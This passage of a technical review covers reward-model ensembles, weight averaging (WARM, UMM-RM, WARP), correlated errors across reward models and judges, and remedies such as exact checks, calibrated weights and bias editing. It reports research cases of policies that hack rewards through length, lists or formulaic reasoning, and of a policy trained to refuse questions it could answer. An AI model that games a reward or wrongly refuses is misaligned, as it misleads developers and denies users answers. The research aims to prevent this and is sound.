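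The accompanying theory assumes that attribute ratings tend to rise with overall preference. Under that assumption, a response with a high overall score is guaranteed a reasonably high average rating, but one attribute can still be poor. The assumption is less likely to hold for objectives that conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together often did worse than models trained on one of them. Neurons that promoted one objective often suppressed the other. Joint training therefore seems better suited to attributes that usually improve together, and separate reward models to objectives that conflict.

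## Averaging the weights of reward models

Ensembles take a lot of compute during reinforcement learning because every member has to score every response the policy generates. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed weight averaged reward models, which average the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, so that reinforcement learning runs only one reward model. Ramé also led the work on rewarded soups.

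### How WARM works

The developer starts from a language model that has finished supervised fine-tuning and adds an output layer that returns a score. This layer trains first, while the rest of the network stays fixed, which helps to stop later training from distorting what the network already knows. The developer then makes *M* copies, fine-tunes each on the same comparisons with slightly different settings, and averages the resulting parameters φ<sub>1</sub> to φ<sub>M</sub>:

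$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The copies must differ enough for their errors to cancel, but stay close enough for linear mode connectivity to hold. Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the comparisons, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network randomly switched off at each training step). They also started some copies from earlier points in the same supervised fine-tuning run, a variant they named Baklava. Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run would take less compute, but it worked less well because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar.

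WARM needs as many training runs as an ensemble of the same size, so it saves memory and computation only when the model is used. In *UMM-RM*'s timing tests, an ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter models took 4.04 times as long as one model to score a batch. WARM's best policy trained for 3,500 steps with 128 summaries per step, or 448,000 in all. Scoring them with an ensemble of six models would have taken 2.7 million passes.

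Averaging weights requires all the models to share an architecture and pre-training. Eisenstein and colleagues found, however, that ensembles gain most from members with different pre-training. The merged model also returns only one score, so the developer cannot penalize disagreement between models or take their lowest score. This may matter little, since the plain mean did best in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

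### Why averaging weights might forget bad labels

When models have similar weights, averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the models' outputs, so WARM should reduce random errors about as well as an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues argue that WARM also has an advantage over an ensemble because it keeps the features that every run learned and weakens those that only a few runs learned, including features a network uses to memorize mislabeled examples.

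Their argument uses a simplified two-layer classifier. An input with correct label *y*, which is 1 or −1, contains several features. Feature *j* appears as *y* times a fixed vector *z*<sup>j</sup>, plus a little noise. The first layer selects features: *f*<sup>j</sup> is 1 if the run learned feature *j* and 0 if it didn't. The second layer, ω, is the sum of the vectors *z*<sup>j</sup> for the selected features. If these vectors are perpendicular to each other, the model's score is

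$$r(x)\approx y\sum_j f^j\cdot f^j\,\|z^j\|^2$$

with one factor *f*<sup>j</sup> from each layer. Let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the probability that a run learns feature *j*. An ensemble averages the product of the two factors, which is still 0 or 1 in each run. Merging averages each layer separately and then multiplies the averages. With many models, the scores approach

$$r_{\text{ensemble}}(x)\approx y\sum_j p_j\,\|z^j\|^2,\qquad r_{\text{merged}}(x)\approx y\sum_j p_j^2\,\|z^j\|^2$$

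A feature that every run learns has a coefficient of 1 in both the ensemble and the merged model. A feature that one run in five learns has a coefficient of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the merged model. Ramé and colleagues add that in a merged network with *L* layers, the coefficient would be *p*<sub>j</sub> to the power *L*, where *p*<sub>j</sub> is the probability that a run learns feature *j*.

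An invented example shows how this could undo memorization. Suppose a training label is wrong, and the features that all runs share favour the truly better response by 1 point. Each run has also memorized the wrong label through its own private feature, which favours the worse response by 3 points. Every model then prefers the worse response by 2 points, and so does their ensemble, however many members it has. When *M* models are merged, each private feature counts 1/*M*² as much, so together the private features favour the worse response by 3/*M* points. With two models, the merged model still prefers the worse response by 0.5 points. With four, it prefers the better response by 0.25 points, and with six, by 0.5 points.

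Every feature in the derivation points to the correct answer, so it contains no wrong labels, and the misleading features in the example above had to be added by hand. Ramé and colleagues infer the effect on memorization from the smaller coefficients. The formula for the second layer also assumes unlimited training data, which would give a network little reason to memorize anything. Real features overlap, and a network can learn them partially. The argument also requires feature *j* to occupy the same place in every network, which is plausible only because the models start from shared parameters.

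Squaring weakens every rare feature, including useful ones. If only one run in five learned to detect a subtle factual error, merging would almost erase that skill. The same squaring made merged policies fall short in the three-response counterexample from *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, where each specialist had learned something the user wanted. WARM should therefore beat an ensemble when the differences between runs are mostly noise. It has no such advantage against a bias that every run learns, because *p*<sub>j</sub> is then 1 and squaring doesn't change it.

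### Tests on summaries

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. A large version of PaLM, a Google language model, compared pairs of summaries in place of human raters, and much smaller PaLM models learned to predict its choices. The main accuracy test used 92,000 comparisons between summaries from policies that had not produced the training data.

With clean labels, merging two reward models was about as accurate on this test as averaging their scores, and both beat the individual models. Ramé and colleagues then swapped 25% of the training labels. The merged model reproduced far fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training pairs, equal or better on held-out pairs of the same kind, and better on the new summaries. The argument about memorization predicts this pattern, but random swaps are a favorable test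 for the argument because different runs can memorize them in different ways.

Next they used the reward models for best-of-*n* sampling, with up to 8 candidates from a PaLM policy and up to 1,000 from a T5 policy. A larger, separately pre-trained PaLM reward model served as the control. With both clean and corrupted labels, a merge of two models selected summaries with higher control scores than an ensemble of the same size or either model alone, and a merge of six did even better. According to the large PaLM labeler, summaries selected with WARM beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time.

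In reinforcement learning, the control score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Increasing the number of merged reward models to six delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Merging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. A policy trained with an ensemble of two reward models began to hack the reward early and reached a clearly lower control score than one trained with a merge of two. The best KL penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, because the policy could move further before its true quality fell.

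The best policy trained with a merge of six reward models won 99.8% of comparisons with the model it started from and 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained with the most accurate of the ten individual models. The second result is a large gain over a reasonable baseline, but the judge was the same PaLM labeler that had supplied the training labels, so the result measures how well training captured that labeler's preferences. It also doesn't show that WARM beats a large ensemble, since Ramé and colleagues tested ensembles of only two models to save computation.

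Their results also suggest that picking one good reward model is hard. On the T5 summaries, the second most accurate model did better in best-of-*n* sampling than the most accurate one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that when language models act as judges, the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train against. Averaging several good candidates makes this choice matter less.

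### Growing a reward model and merging it back

*UMM-RM* gets its variety from a single training run. It turns a supervised fine-tuned language model into a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several parallel versions, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. The method makes eight copies of the feed-forward part of each converted layer. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token, and the router chooses two, four or six of the other seven. In the main experiments, the shared expert supplies 75% of the layer's output and the chosen experts supply the rest.

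The mixture then learns to score responses from comparisons, and afterwards the method merges the eight experts of each layer into one:

$$\Theta_{\text{merged}}=0.75\,\Theta_0+\sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e,\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e=0.25$$

Here Θ<sub>0</sub> holds the shared expert's parameters. The coefficients *g*<sub>e</sub> start equal, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons adjusts them while all other parameters stay fixed. The result is an ordinary dense network. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single reward model and four hours for an ensemble of four. Scoring was as fast as with a single model.

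The reward-hacking test followed Coste and colleagues' general design, with 3,000 steps of PPO and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. With an ordinary reward model based on TinyLlama-1.1B, the gold score rose early and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. With UMM-RM, the gold score peaked higher and then also declined, but it ended well above the ordinary model's. The versions with four or six active experts generally scored above WARM with three models and above ensembles of four.

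GPT-4.1 nano then compared responses from the trained policies. Each cell in the table shows the percentages of comparisons that UMM-RM won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Four active experts | Six active experts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with one ordinary reward model | 30.6 / 23.9 | 36.4 / 21.3 |
| Starting model | 33.7 / 28.8 | 36.4 / 29.3 |
| Ensemble, mean | 11.8 / 17.1 | 22.0 / 17.6 |
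| Ensemble, minimum | 27.0 / 9.6 | 28.3 / 11.5 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 16.5 / 9.6 | 23.9 / 13.7 |

UMM-RM beat the ensemble mean only slightly with six experts and did worse than the mean with four. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. The ordinary reward models were also a weak baseline in the accuracy tests. On helpfulness, one based on Pythia-1.4B chose the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and UMM-RM raised this to 54.8%.

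It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from merging. With six active experts, the merged model's gold score peaked higher but then fell, while the unmerged mixture's score generally kept rising. The shared expert's weight also strongly affected the results. At a weight of 0.1, the gold score declined late in training while the proxy score rose substantially. A weight of 0.5 gave the best final gold score, and 0.75 gave the highest peak.

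### Averaging models of different objectives

A developer could also average a helpfulness reward model with a harmlessness reward model. The merged model would give each response one score, roughly a weighted sum of the two, and the policy would train on that score. The merging coefficient therefore fixes the trade-off before reinforcement learning begins, and a user who wants a different balance needs another reward model and another policy. Merging the reward models again takes seconds, but retraining the policy takes much more compute, and rewarded soups avoid that retraining.

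Ramé and colleagues suggest merging reward models from different groups of labelers, with unequal coefficients, to produce a set of personalized policies. Each policy would still require its own reinforcement learning run.

Their two-layer model also gives a reason to avoid merging across objectives. Weight averaging suppresses features that only one model learned, such as those specific to harmlessness. With coefficients of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, features specific to each objective would be weighted by the squares of those coefficients, 0.64 and 0.04, a ratio of 16 to 1 instead of the intended 4 to 1. Averaging the two models' scores would keep the 4 to 1 ratio.

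It therefore seems better to merge reward models within each objective, train one policy on each merged reward, and then merge the policies. Merging the reward models reduces random errors in each reward, and merging the policies last keeps the trade-off between objectives adjustable. With five reward models for each of three objectives, this takes 15 reward-model training runs but only three reinforcement learning runs.

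### WARP: merging policies trained on one reward

WARM tries to improve the reward itself, while *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) takes the reward as given and uses merging to optimize it with less damage to the policy. The goal is a higher reward at each level of KL divergence from the supervised model, because a policy that moves far from that model tends to forget what it learned in pre-training. WARP merges parameters at three points.

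The first merge happens during reinforcement learning. The usual KL penalty ties the policy to a fixed reference model. WARP ties it to a moving average of the policy's own parameters, updated after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}\leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\text{avg}}+0.01\,\theta$$

This average, which serves as the moving reference, trails the policy by roughly 100 steps, so the KL penalty mainly limits how fast the policy moves. In tests on Google's Gemma 7B model with a fixed reference, the reward stalled at about −0.62 with β = 0.1 and at about −0.46 with β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps. The moving reference allowed higher rewards than the fixed reference did at either β, and a better reward at a given KL divergence.

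The second merge combines policies from independent runs, which use the same reward but see the prompts in a different order. Let δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> be the changes that two runs made to their shared starting model, and let Ω be the angle between them. Spherical interpolation gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{start}}+\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1+\frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

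and WARP applies it separately to each layer. The changes turned out to be nearly perpendicular even though the runs shared a reward. At 90 degrees and λ = 0.5, the formula multiplies each change by 0.71, and the combined change is as long as the originals. A plain average multiplies each by 0.5 and shortens the result to 71% of that length. Averaging specialists in mathematics, code and other skills weakened them for the same reason. In the WARP experiments, spherical interpolation raised the reward and slightly increased the KL divergence, while plain averaging mostly reduced the divergence.

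The third merge moves part of the way back to the starting model:

$$\theta_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}},\qquad 0\le\eta\le1$$

Varying η from 0 to 1 traces a front of trade-offs between reward and KL divergence without further training. If parameter averaging behaves like output averaging, the convexity of the KL divergence implies that a policy with η = 0.3 has at most 30% of the merged policy's divergence. In the experiments, it also kept more than 30% of the reward gain. The front therefore lay above the straight line between the two models. It also lay above the paths the policies followed during training. WARP starts another round of all three merges from the policy with η = 0.3.

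Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two policies each. The front improved in every round, but by less in the later ones. They also compared the policies' answers with those of two Mistral models. In the table, a preference counts as 0.5 for a slightly better answer, 1 for a better one and 1.5 for a much better one, and positive averages favour the Gemma policy.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
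|---|---|---|
| Released Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

After three rounds, the policy also scored 66.8 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 55.6 for the released Gemma model. But three rounds with two policies take 46,000 training steps, about five times the 9,000 in one run, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the merging.

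The front measures the proxy reward, and Ramé and colleagues couldn't check it against a stronger reward model because they trained with the largest one available. They did find one sign of reward hacking. Policies from the third round wrote longer answers than policies from the first round at the same KL divergence, probably because the reward model favoured length. A low divergence therefore didn't prevent the policy from exploiting the reward. Changing the reward to subtract 0.0005 points per token shortened the answers. Merging one policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it also reduced length and improved the front.

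### Use in released models

*Gemma* (2024) describes training Google's first Gemma models with one Bradley–Terry reward function learned from human comparisons. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with improved versions of WARM and WARP, along with BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-*n* sampling. The weight-averaged reward models were trained on human feedback, while other rewards came from running code and checking mathematical answers. Gemma 3 shows that WARM and WARP are practical for a widely released model, but Google changed too many things at once to show how much either contributed.

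Google combined scores again in TranslateGemma. According to *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Gemma 3 for translation with an ensemble of reward models. One detected translation errors, another rated how natural the text sounded, and a general one came from an adapted version of Gemma 3's post-training setup. WARM could not replace the whole ensemble, because the models measure different things and some score individual spans of text instead of the whole response. Google could still have used weight averaging to build the general reward model.

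Other developers have avoided learned reward models where they can. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the software company JetBrains, explains that a program can check the answer to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data. The developers used these checks instead of training a reward model because they thought a reward model's noise might dominate the training signal. Such checks avoid the random errors that WARM is meant to reduce, but they work only for tasks whose answers a program can verify.

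## Errors that all the models share

Averaging scores or parameters reduces only the errors that differ from one model to another. If every reward model overrates long answers, their average does too, and a policy trained on it will learn to write long answers.

### The part that averaging leaves in place

Suppose *J* reward models score the same response. The error of model *j* is the sum of a part *c* that all the models share and a part *u*<sub>j</sub> of its own:

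$$e_j = c + u_j$$

Suppose also that the two parts are independent and average zero over the possible responses, that every model's error has variance σ², and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The shared part then has variance ρσ² and each individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the models divides the variance of the individual parts by *J* but doesn't change the shared part:

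$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

The average of *J* independent models would have an error variance of σ²/*J*. Dividing σ² by the actual variance therefore gives the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would do equally well:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation ρ | Two models | Five models | Nine models | Unlimited models |
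|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 count as about two independent judges. Five models with a correlation of 0.2 are better than any number with a correlation of 0.44, so making the models more different helps more than adding more of them.

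Correlated errors also make averaging five noisy harmlessness models less useful than it appeared earlier. With independent errors, averaging raised the gains in helpfulness and harmlessness from 0.60 to 1.03 each. With an error correlation of 0.44, each gain reaches only 0.76, and it would not exceed 0.82 however many models were averaged.

A systematic bias is simpler still. Let *r*\* be the true reward, and suppose every model adds the same bias *b*(*x*, *y*), such as a bonus for length. For any weights *w*<sub>j</sub> that sum to one,

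$$\sum_j w_j\,(r^*+b+u_j)=r^*+b+\sum_j w_j u_j$$

The weights affect only the last term, so they don't remove the shared error *b*. Taking the minimum score doesn't remove it either, and *b* doesn't affect a variance penalty because it cancels from every difference between models. WARM also keeps *b*, since weight averaging preserves whatever every run learned.

Merging policies has the same limit. Suppose the reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor all include the bonus *b*, and each specialist reaches its optimum with the same KL penalty β. The earlier formula for averaging the specialists' log-probabilities then becomes

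$$\sum_i\lambda_i\log\pi_i=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\beta\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i r_i^*+b\Big)+\text{a term that doesn't depend on } y$$

The shared bias *b* stays at full strength whatever coefficients the user picks. With β = 0.1, a bonus of half a point makes a response about 148 times more likely relative to one without it. A merged policy should have roughly the same bias. If only the harmlessness model has the bias, lowering its coefficient weakens the bias but also weakens harmlessness.

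### Why agreement proves little

Developers can measure how much their reward models disagree, but an ensemble with less disagreement can have a less reliable average. Under the assumptions above, the expected variance of the scores around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*. For five models with σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers this variance from 0.72 to 0.16 but raises the variance of the average error from 0.28 to 0.84.

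Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this problem. Let *q* be the true quality of a response, so that model *j* gives it the score *q* + *e*<sub>j</sub>. Choose any function *h* of the response that averages zero, and define

$$q'=q+h,\qquad e_j'=e_j-h$$

Then *q*′ + *e*<sub>j</sub>′ equals *q* + *e*<sub>j</sub> for every model and every response, so the two descriptions imply the same scores even though they differ on which responses are good.

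Suppose five models all score a confident answer half a point above a cautious one. The confident answer may be that much better, or the two may be equally good and all five models may overrate confidence by half a point. The developer can't tell which is true by collecting more scores from the same models. That requires outside evidence of quality or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

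### How search exploits what is left

A small average error can still matter, because optimization looks for the responses on which the error is largest. Afrin and Shihab consider best-of-*n* sampling with *K* candidates and the ensemble's average score. They assume that the tails of the average error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*. Leaving aside any constant amount by which the models overrate every response to the prompt, they prove that

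$$\mathbb E[\text{overstatement of the chosen response}]\le\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

$$\mathbb E[\text{quality lost compared with the best candidate}]\le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The possible damage grows with the standard deviation of the average error and, very slowly, with the number of candidates. With *v* = 1 and 32 candidates, the first bound is 2.63. Averaging nine models lowers it to 1.87 if their errors have a correlation of 0.44, and to 0.88 if their errors are independent.

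The bound also shows how many candidates an ensemble can choose among before the bound reaches its value for one model and 32 candidates. The number is about 1,000 for nine models with a correlation of 0.44, about 2,600 for unlimited models with the same correlation, and more than 30 trillion for nine independent models.

These are upper limits, so actual losses may be much smaller. When the search adapts to earlier scores, the proof holds only if the errors stay within the same limits after each adaptation. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition by moving the policy towards text that the models score inaccurately.

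In an audit, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem from GSM8K. Together, the five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model and cut overstatement by 0.107. None of the alternatives to the plain mean, including weights based on the models' error correlations, chose detectably better answers. The mean of five picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, while a perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. The models were small, with 360 million parameters in the generator and 7 billion in the largest reward model, and the generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. The audit supports the idea that averaging helps a little, but it is weaker evidence of how much averaging would help current systems.

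The convergence theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that adding models to a biased ensemble only brings the result of training closer to that of a policy trained on the bias. If every model in Gans's three-response example gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.4, the average of a thousand such models still gives the worst response the highest score. A policy with a weak enough KL penalty will then produce that response almost every time.

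### Evidence that models fail together

Eisenstein and colleagues compared trained policies with the preference data and found five habits that even an ensemble of reward models with different pre-training rewarded. Lists appeared in about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data, but in roughly 50% of the answers from trained policies. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters shared with the original post also doubled. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

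The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the reward models apparently all extended this small difference to much longer text. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles measure uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

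The four evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* failed in a similar way on GSM8K. The reward was the average log-probability they gave "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong. In a related run with one evaluator, the formulas included repeating the final answer many times and declaring it the only logical conclusion.

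Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave four tests to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the tests, the models judged how statements relate to each other, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they judged which of two responses was better. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if the models made their errors independently.

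| Test | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the unanimous items. The average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, though the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46.

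Some of the MNLI errors may be reasonable disagreements with a narrow human majority. That explanation doesn't apply to RewardBench, which has fixed answers and the lowest effective number of judges. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may have different errors.

Kohli's panel did no better than the best judge, while Afrin and Shihab's ensemble helped when compared with the average single model. When Afrin and Shihab picked the best model on separate problems, it did no better than the ensemble. A developer can identify the best judge only with correct answers to test against, so averaging protects them from choosing a poor judge, even when it can't improve on the best one.

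*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what a shared error does to a policy. Yue and Vance trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while an abstention earned 0.5. This reward set a trade-off between answering and caution, which the judge's errors could shift.

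In one case, the Llama model correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, but a strict judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals it had known, none of which were in the training questions. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. In another test, they changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

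Using several judges instead of one didn't help, because they often rejected the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they could name before training.

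Judges' errors on single answers did much less harm. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the gap was only 3 points, because the policy had memorized the wrong answers individually. An ensemble therefore helps against a blind spot that only one judge has, but much of the random noise it removes would have had little effect on new questions.

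The usual measurements did not reveal the lost category. Policies trained with these judges refused to give 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, about the same as the 26.6 for policies whose training included random rejections of equal strictness. The difference appeared only when Yue and Vance counted refusals by question type.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, found common weaknesses in eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. Each of the benchmark's 1,203 pairs contains a good answer and a version of it with a particular flaw. Two legal flaws were among the hardest for all eight models to detect. One was leaving out part of a legal test, and the other was dropping words such as "likely" to make a conclusion sound certain. On average, the models preferred the good answer in only 62% and 60% of these pairs, respectively, where guessing would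 give 50%.

By contrast, success on answers with invented court cases ranged from 34% to 98%, and six of the eight models scored above 80%. An ensemble could plausibly outvote the weak models on these answers. These rates show that models are weak on the same kinds of flaw, which is weaker evidence of shared errors than failure on the same pairs.

### Exact checks and human labels

To detect a shared error, the developer needs evidence whose errors are unrelated to the ensemble's. A program that checks mathematical answers can provide it. Gating the other rewards on that check then stops the policy from trading correctness for a reward that is easier to earn.

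Giving the evaluator even a few correct answers can help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it had 1%. These runs used one evaluator rather than four. The policy can't easily distinguish the problems with known answers from the rest, so a trick that exploits the evaluator's errors on other problems sometimes lowers its reward. This is unlikely to work as well if the known answers all come from one recognizable type of problem.

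Exact checks can have systematic errors too. Yue and Vance used an answer key that compared text with short reference answers. On one set of questions, it rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a closer audit accepted. The Llama model trained with this key abstained on 70% of new questions and earned slightly less true reward than before training. In four of six runs, the other model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

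For short factual questions, they also tried removing the judge. They sampled 32 answers from the untrained model and, if at least 20 agreed, treated that answer as correct. Across six combinations of model and dataset, this earned only 0.2 points less true reward on a 100-point scale than using the answer key. But the trained models refused to answer 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states that they had known. The method also relies on the model's confidence, and it did 3.4 points worse than the key in the one combination where the model was badly overconfident. To fix that, they needed some labelled questions to choose a stricter cut-off.

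Most goals in alignment need human judgment. Kohli estimates that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while labels from the nine language models count as 2.0 to 2.5. People are therefore a better source of independent evidence, but they also share errors. If the reward models learned from a group of raters to favour length, new labels from the same group may confirm the bias. The labels should also cover responses from the trained policy, because the habits Eisenstein and colleagues found were rare in the original data.

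Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that limits how far a model's judgments can replace human labels. When the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

A stronger model's judgments can also be a poor substitute for the truth. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, both outside their ensembles. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge they trusted.

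Even if the outside measure is unbiased, noise in it with variance τ² adds τ² to the apparent variance of the shared error, because the same measurement error enters every model's comparison. Afrin and Shihab show that two measures with independent errors can correct this. The covariance, across responses, between the ensemble's errors against the two measures estimates the true error variance. But a useful guarantee requires a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers on GSM8K, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take around 100,000 pairs.

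### Fitting the ensemble to a small labelled set

A small set of true scores is more useful for choosing between a few options than for proving that an ensemble is safe. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict the effect of a reward before training on it. If *r* is the ensemble's score, the optimal policy's average true reward is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*]=\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r^*e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

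A developer can estimate both averages from responses the starting model already produces, then compare several reward models or values of β. In the paper's tests, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though a small β required more. That is a lot of labelling if people supply the true scores. The estimates also leave out any response that never appears in the sample. If the response that the ensemble overrates has a 2% probability, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it.

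The sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP, uses a labelled set to choose the ensemble's weights. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the reference model and several reward models as

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\omega_1}\exp\Big(\sum_{i\ge2}\omega_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The weights ω can be negative and needn't sum to one. To fit them, the method draws several candidates for each calibration prompt, gets their true rewards, and adjusts the weights to raise the average true reward of the candidates the formula would select. An optional penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. At run time, the system draws new candidates from the reference model and selects among them with the fitted weights, so the policy needs no retraining.

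Negative weights can remove a shared bias if the models have it to different degrees. Suppose one model's score is *r*\* + *b* and another's is *r*\* + 2*b*. Any average with positive weights contains at least *b*, but twice the first score minus the second gives *r*\*. The developer needs true scores to find these weights. If both models contain the same *b*, no weights can remove it without removing *r*\* too.

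Correlation limits this method as well. Wang and colleagues work out a case with *m* equally good models, two possible answers and normally distributed evidence. The best achievable accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\rho(m-1))}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ² is the variance of each model's evidence, whose mean is 1. The expression contains the effective number of models again. With σ² = 1, one model is right 84.1% of the time. Nine independent models would reach 99.9%, but nine with a correlation of 0.44 reach 92.1%, and unlimited models reach 93.4%.

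Wang and colleagues report that calibrated weights made the system more robust to faulty rewards in visual question answering and mathematics. Kohli, however, found that weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled data, or by error rates estimated without labels, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote by independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between errors, which are close to the optimal weights in Wang and colleagues' example, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Cancelling errors precisely seems to depend on correlations that are hard to measure accurately from a small sample.

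### Editing a known bias out of a reward model

A developer who can identify a bias can try to remove it from the reward model directly. HARVE does this without retraining. It applies to reward models that score a response as *w*·*h*, where *h* is the list of numbers the network computes for the response and *w* is the final layer's list of weights.

For each known flaw, Liu and colleagues collect examples in which the model prefers the flawed response. They subtract the good response's *h* from the flawed one's, average the differences, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *v* along which the flaw raises the score. With one flaw, the edited weights are

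$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha\,(w\cdot v)\,v$$

When there are several flaws, the same formula removes the part of *w* that lies in any of their directions. At α = 1, the edited weights are perpendicular to *v*, so the flawed and good responses score the same on average over the examples used to find *v*. A larger α makes the good responses score higher on average, which probably explains why the best values for the eight models were all above 1 (1.10 to 2.50).

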